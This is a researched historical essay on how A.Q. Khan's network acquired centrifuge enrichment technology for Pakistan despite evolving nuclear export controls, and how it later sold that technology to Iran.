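# The A.Q. Khan network: covert nuclear procurement under export controls, and its lessons for AI hardware

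## What did Pakistan need to buy, and what did export controls cover?

The A.Q. Khan network was the group of suppliers, middlemen, workshops and Pakistani staff that the metallurgist Abdul Qadeer Khan used to buy uranium enrichment technology for Pakistan from the mid-1970s, and later to sell it to Iran, North Korea and Libya. The trade went on for almost three decades despite export controls, the laws that require a seller to get a government licence before sending listed goods or knowledge abroad. In the early years, much of what Pakistan wanted was not on any control list that exporting countries shared.

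### Enrichment and the gas centrifuge

*The gas centrifuge and nuclear weapons proliferation* (Wood, Glaser and Kemp, 2008) calls producing fissile material, the substance that sustains a nuclear explosion, the most difficult step in building a weapon. A state can either make plutonium in a reactor and extract it from the spent fuel (reprocessing), or enrich uranium by raising its share of the fissile isotope uranium-235. Slightly enriched uranium is used as reactor fuel and highly enriched uranium in weapons. Because uranium's isotopes are chemically identical, an enrichment plant has to separate them by a very small difference in weight.

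A gas centrifuge does this with a hollow cylinder that spins at great speed. Operators feed in uranium in gas form, the spin pushes the heavier molecules towards the wall, and two streams come out, one slightly richer in uranium-235 and the other slightly poorer. A single machine produces almost nothing useful, so a plant links thousands of them in a cascade. Connecting machines in series raises the level of enrichment, and connecting them in parallel raises the quantity. A plant therefore needs many copies of the same precise parts, plus the equipment to drive and connect them.

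The older method, gaseous diffusion, relies on hundreds or thousands of large compressors. Wood and colleagues put its electricity use at about 10,000 watts per square metre of plant, against about 160 for a centrifuge plant, which is roughly the same as a food-service building. A centrifuge plant gives off too little heat to show up in infrared images, and from outside it can look like any other industrial building. Most of its pipes run below atmospheric pressure, so very little gas escapes for inspectors to detect. Wood and colleagues conclude that searching for a covert plant is impractical without already knowing where to look.

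Centrifuges are also the cheapest way to make fuel for nuclear power stations, so a state that has or plans to build reactors can argue that it needs its own supply. But a plant sized to fuel one commercial reactor could produce enough highly enriched uranium for dozens of weapons a year.

### The secrecy agreement of 1960

American officials understood most of this by 1960. Burr (2015), a historian who assembled the declassified records, describes a February 1960 study by Union Carbide, which ran the Oak Ridge nuclear laboratory. The study found that a small clandestine centrifuge plant would not be too difficult to build. A highly industrial country such as West Germany or Sweden might build one in about five years, and a country with little industry might take about eight with outside help. The research director of the US Atomic Energy Commission thought the technology was within reach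 of some 20 countries. A year later, an Oak Ridge chemist, A.E. Cameron, rated the chances of finding a deliberately hidden plant as "very poor".

The Secretary of State, Christian Herter, and the Commission's chairman, John McCone, responded by asking the three allies working on centrifuges (Britain, West Germany and the Netherlands) to classify their research and control its export. The diplomacy succeeded, although historians sometimes treat the effort as a failure. During 1960 and 1961 the four governments reached an unwritten "gentlemen's agreement", and West Germany and the Netherlands classified their projects.

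Keeping the knowledge secret was harder. German scientists had already published a good deal, including data on cascades. News of the talks leaked to a trade journal and then, in October 1960, reached the front pages of the *New York Times* and the *Washington Post*, publicizing a cheaper way to make a bomb. McCone had warned a congressional committee that controlling the secret might be "an almost entirely impossible thing", though he thought it worth trying.

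Any hope of containing centrifuge technology rested on tacit knowledge, the skill that people gain by doing and cannot get from drawings. Jacob Kistemaker, who led the Dutch project, thought this unpublished know-how might be the key to restricting it. At the congressional hearing, Senator Albert Gore Sr. asked whether Brazil, which had bought three laboratory centrifuges from West Germany, was really incapable of copying them. The Commission's director of classification said it was, because the machines were not easy to make. He may well have been right about Brazil. But this secrecy gave little protection against someone inside a European programme. About fifteen years later, Khan, then working in the Netherlands for the British-Dutch-German enrichment consortium Urenco, copied its centrifuge designs, though Pakistan still had to obtain the hardware.

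### The treaty and the trigger list

The Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, in force from 1970, instead allowed nuclear trade on certain conditions. Its Article III.2 forbids parties to provide fissile material, or "equipment or material especially designed or prepared" for processing, using or producing it, to any state without nuclear weapons unless the material comes under safeguards. Safeguards are the accounts and inspections that the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) uses to check that civilian nuclear material stays out of weapons. The treaty did not define "especially designed or prepared", so which equipment and material the rule covered depended on how that phrase was interpreted.

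Fifteen supplier states met in Vienna between 1971 and 1974, under the Swiss professor Claude Zangger, to agree on how to interpret the export rules in the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. According to the Zangger Committee's *History*, they agreed on three conditions for exports to states without nuclear weapons: no use in nuclear explosives, IAEA safeguards, and the same safeguards on anything the buyer re-exported. They also listed the items covered by these conditions, and the IAEA circulated the list in September 1974. It became known as the trigger list because exporting a listed item triggers safeguards.

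The members kept the list narrow. An archive's summary of a British file, *Pages 22-28 from FCO 96991* (2023), credits Britain with a significant part in keeping it as short as possible. The committee wanted items that were readily identifiable and essential to a reactor, and it left out items such as primary coolant pumps and spent-fuel shipping casks. Dual-use goods, which have both industrial and weapons uses, were outside its remit. The suppliers' official history, published by the IAEA as *Communication Received from the Permanent Mission of the Argentine Republic* (2026), explains that a good with ordinary uses cannot count as especially designed for nuclear work.

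Gaps in the treaty's membership also weakened the controls. France, a major exporter, had refused to sign, and American officials feared that it would undercut other exporters by selling listed items without safeguards. India and Pakistan had not joined either.

### India's test and the London guidelines

On 18 May 1974 India exploded a nuclear device. The plutonium came from a Canadian-supplied reactor, and the United States had provided heavy water for India's programme. The National Security Archive's *Declassified Documents Show Henry Kissinger's Major Role in the 1974 Initiative* (2014) reports that Kissinger, then Secretary of State, admitted to the Canadian foreign minister that American safeguards had been "lousy" and authorised a secret approach to the other main exporters. Stewart and Sultan (2019), in *India, Pakistan and the NSG*, add that the initiative was aimed as much at Pakistan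 as at India, since Pakistan had made clear it would follow India in building a bomb.

The Nuclear Suppliers Group (NSG) began in April 1975, when the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France, West Germany, Canada and Japan met in London. West Germany and Japan were unlikely to take part without France, which feared both isolation and appearing to join a cartel. Kissinger therefore promised the French that the group would decide by consensus, leave existing contracts alone and keep its meetings confidential. His advisers knew that these terms meant the group could go no further than its most reluctant member would accept.

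The group had its guidelines by the end of 1975, and the IAEA published them in February 1978 on behalf of fifteen governments. The guidelines called for assurances of peaceful use, physical protection, safeguards on every trigger-list export, and restraint in selling enrichment and reprocessing technology. Unlike the Zangger Committee's list, they covered technology, including the know-how for running a centrifuge plant, as well as equipment. They were not legally binding, and each government applied them through its own laws.

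The 1978 export controls did not require full-scope safeguards because France would not accept them. Such safeguards require a buyer to open all its nuclear facilities to inspection, not just those that use the imported item. The trigger list also still left out dual-use goods, so it covered a finished centrifuge but omitted many of the materials, machines and electrical devices that a capable workshop could use to build and run one.

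### The grey area

British officials called such goods the "grey area". One official, quoted in *Finally a functional regime* (Stewart, 2025), wrote in January 1979 that treating every such export as sensitive would seriously penalise British firms, but that if the government accepted any end use that sounded reasonable, some of the goods might go elsewhere.

The group had raised the subject between 1975 and 1977 without seriously discussing it, and after September 1977 it held no full session until March 1991. France opposed further meetings, partly because it expected developing countries to object to suppliers who seemed to be ganging up on them. The Carter administration cared most about reprocessing and had put its effort into a new international study of nuclear fuel cycles. Joseph Nye, its official in charge of non-proliferation, later told Stewart that this study had put off the dispute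 over full-scope safeguards indefinitely.

Stewart thinks that if the group had kept meeting, governments would probably have used it to coordinate controls on the dual-use goods that Pakistan and Iraq were seeking. That seems right, but it is less certain that they would have agreed on a common list. France had said it wanted no nuclear counterpart to CoCom, the Western committee that restricted exports to the Soviet bloc, and even in Britain, which pressed hardest for action, the trade ministry was reluctant.

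Britain's handling of inverters illustrates the problem. An inverter supplies an electric motor with current at a chosen frequency. Most are ordinary industrial products, such as those used in lifts, but a small subset is suitable for centrifuges. As early as 1976 Britain had information that Pakistan might be looking for some, and officials inferred that it was building a centrifuge plant. Britain did not place inverters under export control until the autumn of 1978, after at least one shipment had gone. The trade official who gave way recorded his misgivings about the effect on non-nuclear trade.

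Britain had no meeting at which to raise the matter, so it wrote to other governments one at a time. It began with five countries it believed made the devices (the United States, West Germany, the Netherlands, France and Switzerland) and six more that might. It did not approach the Soviet Union, although the Soviets belonged to the suppliers' group, because it feared Moscow would exploit the affair in its relations with Pakistan.

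### Washington's case-by-case campaign

In November 1978 the United States joined in, sending a demarche, a formal diplomatic request, to twelve governments. The National Security Archive's *Early Phase of Campaign Brought U.S.-Pakistani Relations to Their "Lowest Ebb"* (2011) reproduces the exchange. The first American message was mainly about a reprocessing plant at Chashma that France had begun and then abandoned, and mentioned inverters in passing. The British message, sent at about the same time, focused on the inverters.

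Most governments agreed that there was a problem and promised to act. Canada and Japan were surprised that Pakistan would try to finish the plant, or that it had a weapons programme at all. The Dutch foreign minister cooperated fully, understandably given what Khan had taken from the Netherlands. A West German diplomat doubted that Pakistan had such intentions and called his country's controls "more than adequate", although Pakistan had already bought significant amounts of dual-use technology there. Sweden worried about how it could restrict goods that were not on the trigger list. Washington was sending demarches because the list left these goods out, but the same omission could make a government hesitate to act.

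The United States had made about 300 demarches by August 1981, when Richard Williamson of the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency reviewed the campaign. Williamson (1981), in *Report on Diplomatic Actions Taken Concerning Foreign, Nuclear-Related Supplies to Pakistan*, described its purpose as delay. Pakistan was short of engineers and managers, so it would be slow to make for itself what it could not get from industry in more advanced countries. He judged the effort "relatively successful", more so for enrichment than for reprocessing. The demarches had stopped supplies of centrifuge rotors from Switzerland, for example, and of centrifuge bellows from France, though 1,000 bellows had already gone through. West Germany halted sales of inverters and other items after a series of approaches.

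This is useful evidence, but it comes from the agency that helped to write the demarches, and it counts only the orders that intelligence services noticed. The CIA was more pessimistic in December 1978, a month after the campaign began. It warned that the best efforts so far had not been enough and that Pakistan might still obtain the main components it lacked. The allies' interest did not grow much either. In November 1979 the American envoy Gerard Smith visited London, Paris, The Hague and Bonn to ask for a tougher line and, according to another collection from the National Security Archive, found "little enthusiasm".

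The common rules tightened a little in the meantime. In 1981 Britain proposed multilateral controls on centrifuge components. It chose the Zangger Committee because its membership was wider and its authority came from the treaty. The committee added equipment for centrifuge enrichment to its trigger list in February 1984, according to NTI's *Zangger Committee (ZAC)*. But the list could still cover only items especially designed for nuclear use, so parts and machine tools that also had non-nuclear uses stayed off it.

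### Iraq and the dual-use list of 1992

Iraq, a party to the Non-Proliferation Treaty, finally prompted the suppliers to act. In 1982 it began to buy equipment for electromagnetic enrichment, a laborious method from the Second World War that Cameron's 1961 report had dismissed as too unappealing for anyone to choose. According to exportcontrols.info's *Case Studies of Illicit Procurement Networks*, no nation explicitly controlled these items in the 1980s. The Iraqis still ordered them carefully to avoid making sellers suspicious.

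In 1987 Iraq started its own covert centrifuge programme. That year it bought a share of H+H Metalform, a German maker of metal-forming machines, which then supplied the programme with equipment, components and expertise, as exportcontrols.info's *Iraq's Acquisition of Gas Centrifuge Technology* recounts. Several German engineers also helped. H+H was one of many firms in Europe, Japan and the United States through which Iraq sought arms and technology.

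Missing control lists explain only part of the sensitive trade. The Wisconsin Project's *Licensing Mass Destruction*, a study of American exports to Iraq from 1985 to 1990, found that the US Commerce Department had violated its own procedures by failing to refer nuclear technology cases to the Energy Department. Some of the sensitive trade therefore went through officials who had the power to question it.

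After the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors with a UN Security Council mandate uncovered an enrichment programme in Iraq that was expected to yield large amounts of highly enriched uranium by the mid-1990s. The IAEA named the companies whose equipment its inspectors had found, which was controversial. It cautioned that the inspectors did not know whether those companies had sold to Iraq directly, since the Iraqis often used intermediaries (Los Angeles Times, 1991). The suppliers' group later explained in *Why were the NSG Part 2 Guidelines created?* that a large part of the secret effort had consisted of buying dual-use items that the guidelines did not cover and using them to build items on the trigger list.

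British officials had met this grey area in 1976. Carlton Thorne, who chaired the working group on the new rules, said that the dual-use problem was known before the war, but that the war created the support for an early agreement. The Nuclear Suppliers Group met in The Hague in March 1991, and its experts held four sessions over nine months. In April 1992, in Warsaw, it adopted a second set of guidelines with a list of dual-use goods. According to Hansard (1992), the record of the British parliament, 27 countries were participating and the target for bringing the rules into effect was the end of 1992.

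Governments also agreed to tell one another when they refused a dual-use sale, and to consult the government that had refused before approving the same transfer. This made it harder for a buyer to try one country after another. Full-scope safeguards became a condition for new trigger-list exports, now that France was preparing to join the treaty, which it did that August. The guidelines remained voluntary, and each government still decided on its own licences. The suppliers deliberately kept the dual-use list narrow, limiting it to items they considered significant and controllable. Unlisted goods stayed outside the common rules until the suppliers added a catch-all control in 2004. These changes came after Pakistan already had working centrifuges, which Stewart dates to 1978.

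## How did Pakistan buy an enrichment plant abroad?

Pakistan built its enrichment plant from stolen designs and from parts it bought abroad, many of them from firms that already supplied Urenco. Abdul Qadeer Khan provided the designs and the names of the firms. He took a job in Amsterdam in May 1972, soon after finishing a doctorate in metallurgy in Belgium. His employer, FDO, was an engineering consultancy that worked for Ultra-Centrifuge Nederland (UCN), the Dutch partner in Urenco.

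### Khan at FDO

Khan's appointment broke Urenco's rules. A foreigner needed approval from a committee of the three partner governments before seeing most centrifuge secrets, according to *Peddling Peril*, Albright's 2010 history, which draws on a secret Dutch government report from 1979. FDO avoided the committee by saying that Khan would do only metallurgical research and see only less sensitive papers. His supporters there also told security officers that he wanted to settle in the West permanently, and nobody later checked whether he had applied for citizenship. The Dutch security service, the BVD, looked into him and found nothing suspicious. According to the 1979 report, it was "highly unlikely" that the economics ministry would have approved him.

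Khan's clearance covered only low-level Dutch information, but his colleagues liked him and ignored the limit. According to *A. Q. Khan Nuclear Chronology* (Laufer, 2005), he visited the enrichment plant at Almelo within a week of starting, without clearance but with his employer's consent, and went back many times. His work also took him to firms that made parts for Urenco. In late 1974, he was asked to translate documents on the German centrifuges because he knew German and Dutch. Laufer writes that he had unsupervised access to the documents for 16 days.

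According to Albright, Khan had detailed designs of two Dutch centrifuges and one German one, and some knowledge of more advanced types. Pakistan based its first two centrifuge types, the P-1 and the more productive P-2, on these designs. Sources disagree about the origin of the P-1. Laufer traces it to a German design, while Albright and *Project Butter Factory* (Slijper 2007), a study of the Dutch side of the trade, trace it to the Dutch ones. Albright gives a plausible reason, that the Dutch type was much easier to build. Khan maintained that he had developed both machines from general information. The Dutch evidence strongly contradicts this, and a book review from the Arms Control Association calls him the least reliable of the scientists who have described the programme.

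### The offer to Bhutto

In September 1974, four months after India's nuclear test, A.Q. Khan wrote to Pakistan's prime minister, Zulfikar Ali Bhutto, and offered his services. Bhutto passed the letter to Munir Ahmad Khan, the head of the Pakistan Atomic Energy Commission, who was then trying to buy a French plant for extracting plutonium. Munir Khan asked S.A. Butt, a science official at the embassy in Brussels, to find out whether the writer was genuine, and Butt reported that he was.

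A.Q. Khan met Bhutto in Karachi that December, and early in 1975 Munir Khan recommended a secret centrifuge project. Munir Khan put the engineer Sultan Bashiruddin Mahmood in charge of it and made Butt responsible for buying. A.Q. Khan returned to his job in Amsterdam. During 1975 he took packets of classified drawings home and reportedly sent Butt design information and lists of suppliers regularly. FDO also let his wife translate classified documents, though she had no clearance.

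It is unclear whether Khan began as a volunteer. Urenco officials suspected that Pakistan had recruited him soon after he joined FDO, while the Dutch investigators of 1979 thought it unlikely that Pakistan had planted him there. A UCN employee told them that in 1974 Khan had made his own enquiries at German and Swiss firms that supplied centrifuge components. Albright takes this as some evidence that Khan was gathering information before he met Bhutto, but it doesn't show that anyone had asked him to.

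### The first orders

Khan had seen that Urenco relied on specialist contractors to make its parts, and he realised that Pakistan could buy from them too. He later wrote that building the necessary industry at home would have taken so long that the project would have died early. Albright agrees, noting that Pakistani firms could not make the special metals a centrifuge needs and lacked the equipment and technicians to machine them precisely enough.

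The buying began in August 1975. In Albright's account, Butt telephoned Emerson Electric Industrial Controls, an American-owned company, to ask about inverters, which power centrifuge motors. He said he worked for Belgo-Nucléaire, a well-known Belgian nuclear company. Emerson knew that a Dutch firm, Comprimo, had developed this type of inverter specifically for Urenco, and could not see why a Belgian company would want it. Emerson told Comprimo, and the news reached UCN. Laufer gives the same month and goods but says Butt contacted a Dutch company. The two accounts may describe the same episode, since Comprimo was Dutch.

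That autumn the Pakistani embassy in Brussels sent a French company, Metalimphy, an order for equipment that the company's officials could match to a particular UCN report. In October, at a nuclear trade fair in Basel, UCN staff overheard Khan asking their suppliers suspicious questions. He also asked a Dutch manufacturer, VDT, about steel tubes for one of his "connections". VDT wrote a proposal but got no reply.

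August 1975 is therefore a firm date for the first known approach to a supplier, but a less certain date for the first purchase. Either way, the buying started after the Zangger Committee's 1974 trigger list but before the Nuclear Suppliers Group settled its guidelines at the end of 1975, and Butt was already lying about his employer. Both facts matter to the later argument over whether export controls drove the trade underground.

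The Dutch authorities moved Khan to less sensitive work in October but decided not to arrest him. On 15 December he left for Pakistan, supposedly on holiday. According to Laufer, he took copied blueprints and contact details for nearly 100 companies that supplied centrifuge parts and materials. In January Khan asked a colleague, Frits Veerman, to collect the papers he had left in his filing cabinet and give them to his wife, but Veerman refused. The Dutch government did not tell Britain or West Germany what had happened, although a treaty required it to, and British and West German firms had no warning about the new customer.

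In Pakistan, Khan first worked under Munir Khan and quarrelled with the commission. In July 1976 Bhutto gave him control of the enrichment programme and his own organisation, the Engineering Research Laboratory, at Kahuta near Islamabad. The laboratory was later renamed after him.

### How the buying worked

A 2007 dossier from the International Institute for Strategic Studies, a London research institute, describes a system of embassies, front companies, false end users, friendly countries and Pakistanis living abroad. *A review of Nuclear Black Markets* (Mian, 2007) summarises the dossier and says the buyers paid whatever it took to make a deal. Embassy staff such as Butt found suppliers and placed some orders themselves. For others they used a front company, a firm that hides the real buyer. The company claimed the goods were for an ordinary civilian purpose, sometimes with a document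 naming a false end user, and sent them on. In a 1999 interview quoted in *Preventing Illegal Exports* (Albright, 2001), Khan said his programme had depended mainly on such companies, including some in Japan and Singapore. They added commissions of 15 to 25 per cent to the original price.

Pakistan also bought parts and materials instead of whole machines. Nobody would openly sell it a complete enrichment plant, but many of the parts had ordinary uses and fell into the gap in the control lists. A supplier who saw one order might not know what the other orders were for. British officials described the buying as "piecemeal" in 1978, according to a diplomatic cable held by the Wilson Center, and inferred a centrifuge plant only by considering the purchases together. The journalist Mark Hibbs found that after the late 1970s, Khan's laboratory also hid forbidden components inside larger "junk"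 orders. Arms Control Wonk's *The A.Q. Khan network* says this was likely done to disguise the item or to overwhelm the officials who checked exports.

Henk Slebos, a Dutch metallurgist who had studied with Khan in Delft, is among the best-documented suppliers. Slijper reconstructs his career from court papers, leaked Dutch files and interviews. Slebos worked until 1976 for a firm that did explosive metalworking for UCN. According to his former boss, the firm dismissed him because Urenco had complained about his curiosity. Early in 1977 Khan asked him to supply the project, and he did so for decades. He said he delivered everything from electronics to construction materials, "all kinds of things that were not forbidden to deal in".

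The largest publicly known Dutch sale of centrifuge material was of the tubes that Khan had asked about in 1975. Between November 1976 and September 1979, VDT exported 6,200 of them to Pakistan, with Slebos as a middleman. Customs officers held a last batch of 300 at Amsterdam's airport. VDT's managers believed that the tubes were for centrifuges, and the economics ministry had known of the deal from the start. VDT still won in court in 1984, because prosecutors could not prove that the tubes were developed specifically for centrifuges. The words "especially designed or prepared" in the Non-Proliferation Treaty had left the same loophole. Slebos had meanwhile found a French firm, also a UCN subcontractor, to do further work on tubes of this kind. That work may be the source of the 1,000 French centrifuge bellows that Williamson counted in 1981 as having slipped through export controls.

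FDO, Khan's former employer, also traded with him. Its sales manager went to Pakistan three times between 1976 and 1979 and briefed the BVD before and after each trip. In 1979 the company had Pakistani orders for vacuum and measuring equipment worth 1.3 million guilders (about €600,000). According to WISE International's summary, a Dutch government report concluded that Khan could still get sensitive materials and technology through his contacts after he left the Netherlands.

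In one 1981 deal, the electronics company Philips sold equipment worth 800,000 guilders to a Swiss front company that was little more than a postal address. Slebos had set up the company through a tax adviser in Zurich. The Swiss company resold the goods to a cover company in Islamabad and made a profit of 450,000 guilders that year. Philips also paid Slebos a commission.

Suppliers had motives and excuses besides money. The institute's dossier mainly blames weak export controls and the fatalism of Western suppliers, and quotes their reasoning: "If we do not do it, others will." Slebos said that he had dealt with "maybe even 1,000" European companies. This is a salesman's rough figure, and ten times the length of Khan's original list, but it gives an idea of how many firms a government would have had to watch.

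The suppliers were sometimes right that someone else would sell. In the mid-1980s Dutch officials refused Slebos permission to supply a Japanese lathe, supposedly for a fertiliser company in Rawalpindi. His lawyers, who had an obvious interest in saying so, told the court that the company had bought two identical machines directly from Japan a few months later. In 1982 he sought metal parts that officials feared were for a bomb. At least three firms eventually refused him, but the newspaper *NRC Handelsblad* later reported that a Turkish associate had got some of the parts to Pakistan. Still, a new seller did not always appear at once or offer the same quality, and American officials were counting on that when they aimed only for delay.

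Pakistan kept buying despite pressure on suppliers. By 1982 American intelligence had detected an increase in its secret purchases, according to the Wilson Center's *New Documents Spotlight Reagan-era Tensions over Pakistani Nuclear Program*.

### The inverters

Britain's attempt to stop exports of inverters to Pakistan can be followed almost month by month. On 28 March 1978 a British diplomat in Washington gave the State Department a paper on the subject. *UK Inquiry on Exports of Inverters to Pakistan* contains the paper and a covering memo by Locke (1978), the official who received it. The order Britain had learnt of in 1976 was with Emerson, and the stated user was an ordnance factory in Rawalpindi. Officials had found no legal way to stop it. Now Emerson had a second enquiry, with a slightly changed specification, and American and West German firms were competing for the order.

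The British asked whether the trigger list covered inverters. Locke thought they might fall within its spirit "if not the letter". He also said the United States had no information about any centrifuge work in Pakistan. According to Laufer's chronology, Pakistan first enriched uranium a week later, on 4 April.

Pakistan bought some of the goods indirectly. In Hansard's *HC Deb 21 July 1978 vol 954 cc454-5W* (1978), the Labour MP Frank Allaun asked about inverters that a German company, TEAM, had bought for Pakistan. The minister, Tony Benn, replied that equipment specially designed for centrifuge plants had not needed a licence at the time but now did. This first tightening brought British law into line with the trigger list, including its gap on dual-use goods.

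The British government then debated whether to control inverter exports in general. *Page 159 from FCO 372113* (2023), part of an online archive's summary of a Foreign Office file, describes a letter objecting to the idea. The writer pointed out that officials would have to investigate the end use of a great many harmless exports, and that several countries made inverters. The letter also argued that a ban might force firms to break contracts and still only delay Pakistan. The Foreign Office largely accepted that a ban might only delay Pakistan, according to *Pages 75-80 from FCO 372113* (2023), but thought that delay might be the best result available and was worth having.

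An earlier contract had already given Pakistan similar inverters, engineers trained to run and repair them, and comprehensive design information. *Pages 125-129 from FCO 372113* (2023) records technical advice that Pakistan could therefore have the inverters copied by an ordinary electronics manufacturer or build them from components on sale. The earlier sale had passed on some of the tacit knowledge whose absence was supposed to hold such a buyer back. *Pages 99-105 from FCO 372113* (2023) shows that British officials also worried that if they stopped the order, a foreign competitor would take it, which would hurt the British manufacturer without helping non-proliferation. Britain therefore approached other governments that autumn.

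Ministers decided to require an export licence for the inverters and to refuse it. From 9 November 1978 the rule covered any inverter within a stated range of electrical output, whatever its purpose and destination. It isn't clear how much of the order had already shipped. In Hansard's *HC Deb 11 July 1979 vol 970 c200W* (1979), Allaun said that a third had reached Pakistan and that the rest was finished and still in the factory. The minister who answered him neither confirmed nor denied the figure. An official reply summarised in *Page 9 from FCO 372113* (2023) describes a shipment in August 1978 as a common power supply system unconnected to the contract.

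The government soon had to extend the licence requirement to the parts and sub-assemblies of inverters, as Hansard's *HC Deb 02 July 1979 vol 969 c431W* (1979) records. This closed the route that the technical advisers had foreseen. In 1980 Emerson told officials about another possible order for Pakistan. The company had lost money when the government blocked its earlier contract, held through a Welsh intermediary called Weargate, and it was willing to supply the new order, though it knew how bad this would look. *Pages 8-9 from FCO 961107 Nuclear Power Matters in Pakistan 1980* (2023) describes officials asking for technical advice and discussing yet another amendment, with little confidence that it would work. Presumably the existing controls did not cover the new order, since officials would otherwise have had no need to amend them.

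Within about a year, Britain extended its export controls from specially designed equipment to inverters in general and then to their parts, each time after an order or a warning. Pakistan could change the specification, use an intermediary or try another country. The ban probably delayed Pakistan and raised its costs, but its engineers had already learnt to use the equipment.

### The French reprocessing plant

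Pakistan was also openly trying to buy the means to make a bomb. Sarkar (2019), in *U.S. Policy to Curb West European Nuclear Exports, 1974-1978*, dates Pakistan's contract with the French firm SGN for a plutonium reprocessing plant to December 1974. France, Pakistan and the IAEA signed a safeguards agreement for the plant in March 1976.

Washington pressed both France and Pakistan to give up the sale. In September 1975 the French government said it would not cancel the sale but would not oppose American efforts to talk Pakistan out of it. If Pakistan withdrew, France would not have to compensate its industry, and President Valéry Giscard d'Estaing would not appear to have given in to the Americans. His prime minister, Jacques Chirac, publicly refused even to discuss the contract with Washington. The United States offered favours in return for French restraint on nuclear exports. In May 1976,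 for example, Kissinger advised President Gerald Ford to make an exception to American policy and let an American company sell an advanced computer to the French nuclear weapons programme.

Chirac resigned that August, and Giscard set up a council to supervise nuclear exports. France announced that it would sell no more reprocessing plants, and by September 1978 it had cancelled the sale to Pakistan. Documents published by the National Security Archive show that France still would not confirm the cancellation in writing, partly because the government feared its domestic opponents. Pakistan tried to finish the plant by itself, but the building stood empty for decades.

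West European governments had commercial reasons to resist American calls for restraint in nuclear exports. Sarkar reports that France's share of nuclear plant exports to the non-communist world rose from 5.5 per cent in the late 1960s to 18 per cent in the late 1970s, and West Germany's from 7.5 to 20 per cent. Neither country had enough demand at home to keep its industry busy, and both saw the American calls as an attempt to take away their customers. West Germany's economics ministry, which issued export licences, favoured exports. Sarkar finds that Washington had more success with France, where the state controlled the industry and wanted things Washington could give, than with West Germany, where many firms were involved and Washington had little to offer.

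Her German case is about sales to India, but the contrast helps explain what happened in Pakistan. The French plant was one large contract that one government could cancel. The centrifuge parts came from many firms in several countries, each selling small quantities of goods that also had other uses.

The reprocessing plant also held American attention while the centrifuge purchases went ahead. Albright writes that senior officials learnt of Khan's project only in 1978, weeks after France agreed to cancel the reprocessing deal. Kahuta had enriched its first uranium that April. In September, the State Department prepared a briefing for Congress that mentioned Pakistan "shopping around" for centrifuge technology but stressed the "enormous" difficulty of developing it.

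### Uranium from Kahuta and help from China

That first enrichment came from working prototypes of the P-1, and Pakistan was still far from having a bomb. Khan later claimed that Kahuta was producing weapon-grade uranium by 1982. According to Laufer, Pakistan first had enough of it for one weapon in the mid-1980s. Both could be right, since a plant can enrich uranium to weapon grade years before it has made enough for a weapon. The later date is safer to rely on because it doesn't depend on Khan's word.

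By then Pakistan also had help from China. In November 1978, when Britain and the United States were deciding whom to warn about inverters, the State Department wrote that it did not believe China would assist a Pakistani weapons effort. The National Security Archive calls this a serious misjudgment and cites press reports from 2009 that Chinese nuclear aid had begun in 1976. According to Laufer, Khan obtained blueprints in the early 1980s for a bomb that China had tested in 1966. Chinese weapon plans turned up in Libya two decades later among the goods and papers the Khan network had sold there, which is good evidence that a design was transferred.

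The evidence that China supplied uranium is weaker. The *Washington Post* reported in 2009, based on Khan's own written accounts, that China had given Pakistan enough weapon-grade uranium for two bombs in 1982. If Khan was telling the truth, Pakistan had the material for a weapon before Kahuta could supply it. In that case, the enrichment plant's output would be a better measure of the delay that export controls imposed than the date of Pakistan's first usable bomb.

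## How did Khan turn from buyer to seller, and did Pakistan's government know?

From the mid-1980s, Khan's laboratory moved from the P-1 centrifuge to the more productive P-2, which left it with machines and parts Pakistan no longer needed. Much of what Khan first sold abroad came from this surplus. He also reportedly began ordering twice as many components as the Pakistani programme required. Laufer writes that Western intelligence services missed the change because they thought he was buying only for Pakistan.

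Kahuta had a legitimate reason to order spares, which weakens the large orders as evidence of a plan to export. *Dr. Khan's Nuclear WalMart* (Clary, 2004) describes how the plant's engineers put speed before precision and lost so many machines in the first five years that Pakistan had to spend heavily to replace them. Anyone outside the laboratory would also have found it hard to tell spares from stock for sale.

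Khan could also sell his knowledge of suppliers, which had taken him years and a great deal of money to build up, so another state could pay him and skip that work. According to the 2007 dossier from the International Institute for Strategic Studies, as quoted by the Independent Institute, an American think tank, the network's European members earned much more from exports than from Pakistan's own orders, and many of them stayed with Khan when he turned to selling. *The A.Q. Khan Illicit Nuclear Trade Network and Implications for Nonproliferation Efforts* (Albright and Hinderstein, 2006) lists business for these collaborators among the reasons for the trade, along with profit, pan-Islamic feeling and hostility to Western controls.

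Starting in 1987, scientists at the laboratory published technical papers on centrifuges that included details the United States and European governments would have kept secret. Albright and Hinderstein suggest in *Unraveling the A. Q. Khan and Future Proliferation Networks* that the papers may also have served as advertising.

Khan could also move goods without answering many questions. An aide to General Pervez Musharraf, who took power in a coup in October 1999, said Khan had had "a completely blank check" at his laboratory and could buy anything at any price, according to the US Congressional Research Service's *Pakistan's Nuclear Proliferation Activities and the Recommendations of the 9/11 Commission* (updated May 2005). Pakistan had given him these freedoms so that he could import in secret, but they worked just as well for exports. He could order aircraft to collect parts and get containers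 through customs, and programmes under the defence ministry were exempt from the normal export controls.

### Iran

Iran was the first known customer. In the mid-1980s it was trying to revive a nuclear programme that had lost about $10 billion in Western contracts after the 1979 revolution. It obtained uranium conversion technology from China, but nobody would sell it the other plants needed to make reactor fuel. Iranian officials later told the IAEA that they had then decided to get enrichment technology on the black market. The IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement and relevant provisions of Security Council* (2007) records that the head of Iran's atomic energy organisation proposed the plan to the prime minister on 28 February 1987 and received his endorsement five days later.

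One handwritten page survives from the offer an intermediary made that year. It lists a disassembled centrifuge with drawings, plans for a complete plant, materials for 2,000 machines, workshop equipment, and the means to turn uranium gas into metal and cast it, a step towards a bomb. According to the IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement in the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2005), Iran said it had taken only drawings and some parts of one or two centrifuges. Iran also had a document on casting uranium metal, which it said the network had supplied without being asked.

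The price is uncertain. Laufer cites reported prices for the whole package ranging from tens to hundreds of millions of dollars, and Iran says it bought only a small part. He also mentions a supposed deal to help Iran build a plant with 50,000 P-1 machines. That deal is hard to reconcile with the programme Iran described to inspectors, which had three researchers until 1993. The IAEA found nothing inconsistent with Iran's description, though its finding relied partly on Iranian officials and documents.

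Iran and Pakistan disagree about what happened after the 1987 deal. Iran maintained that it had no further contact with the network until 1993. According to Laufer, Pakistan's government acknowledged shipments of P-1 parts between 1989 and 1991 but claimed that there were none later. Pakistan's claim about the later years is certainly wrong, because shipping papers, network members and Iran itself all confirm deliveries in the mid-1990s.

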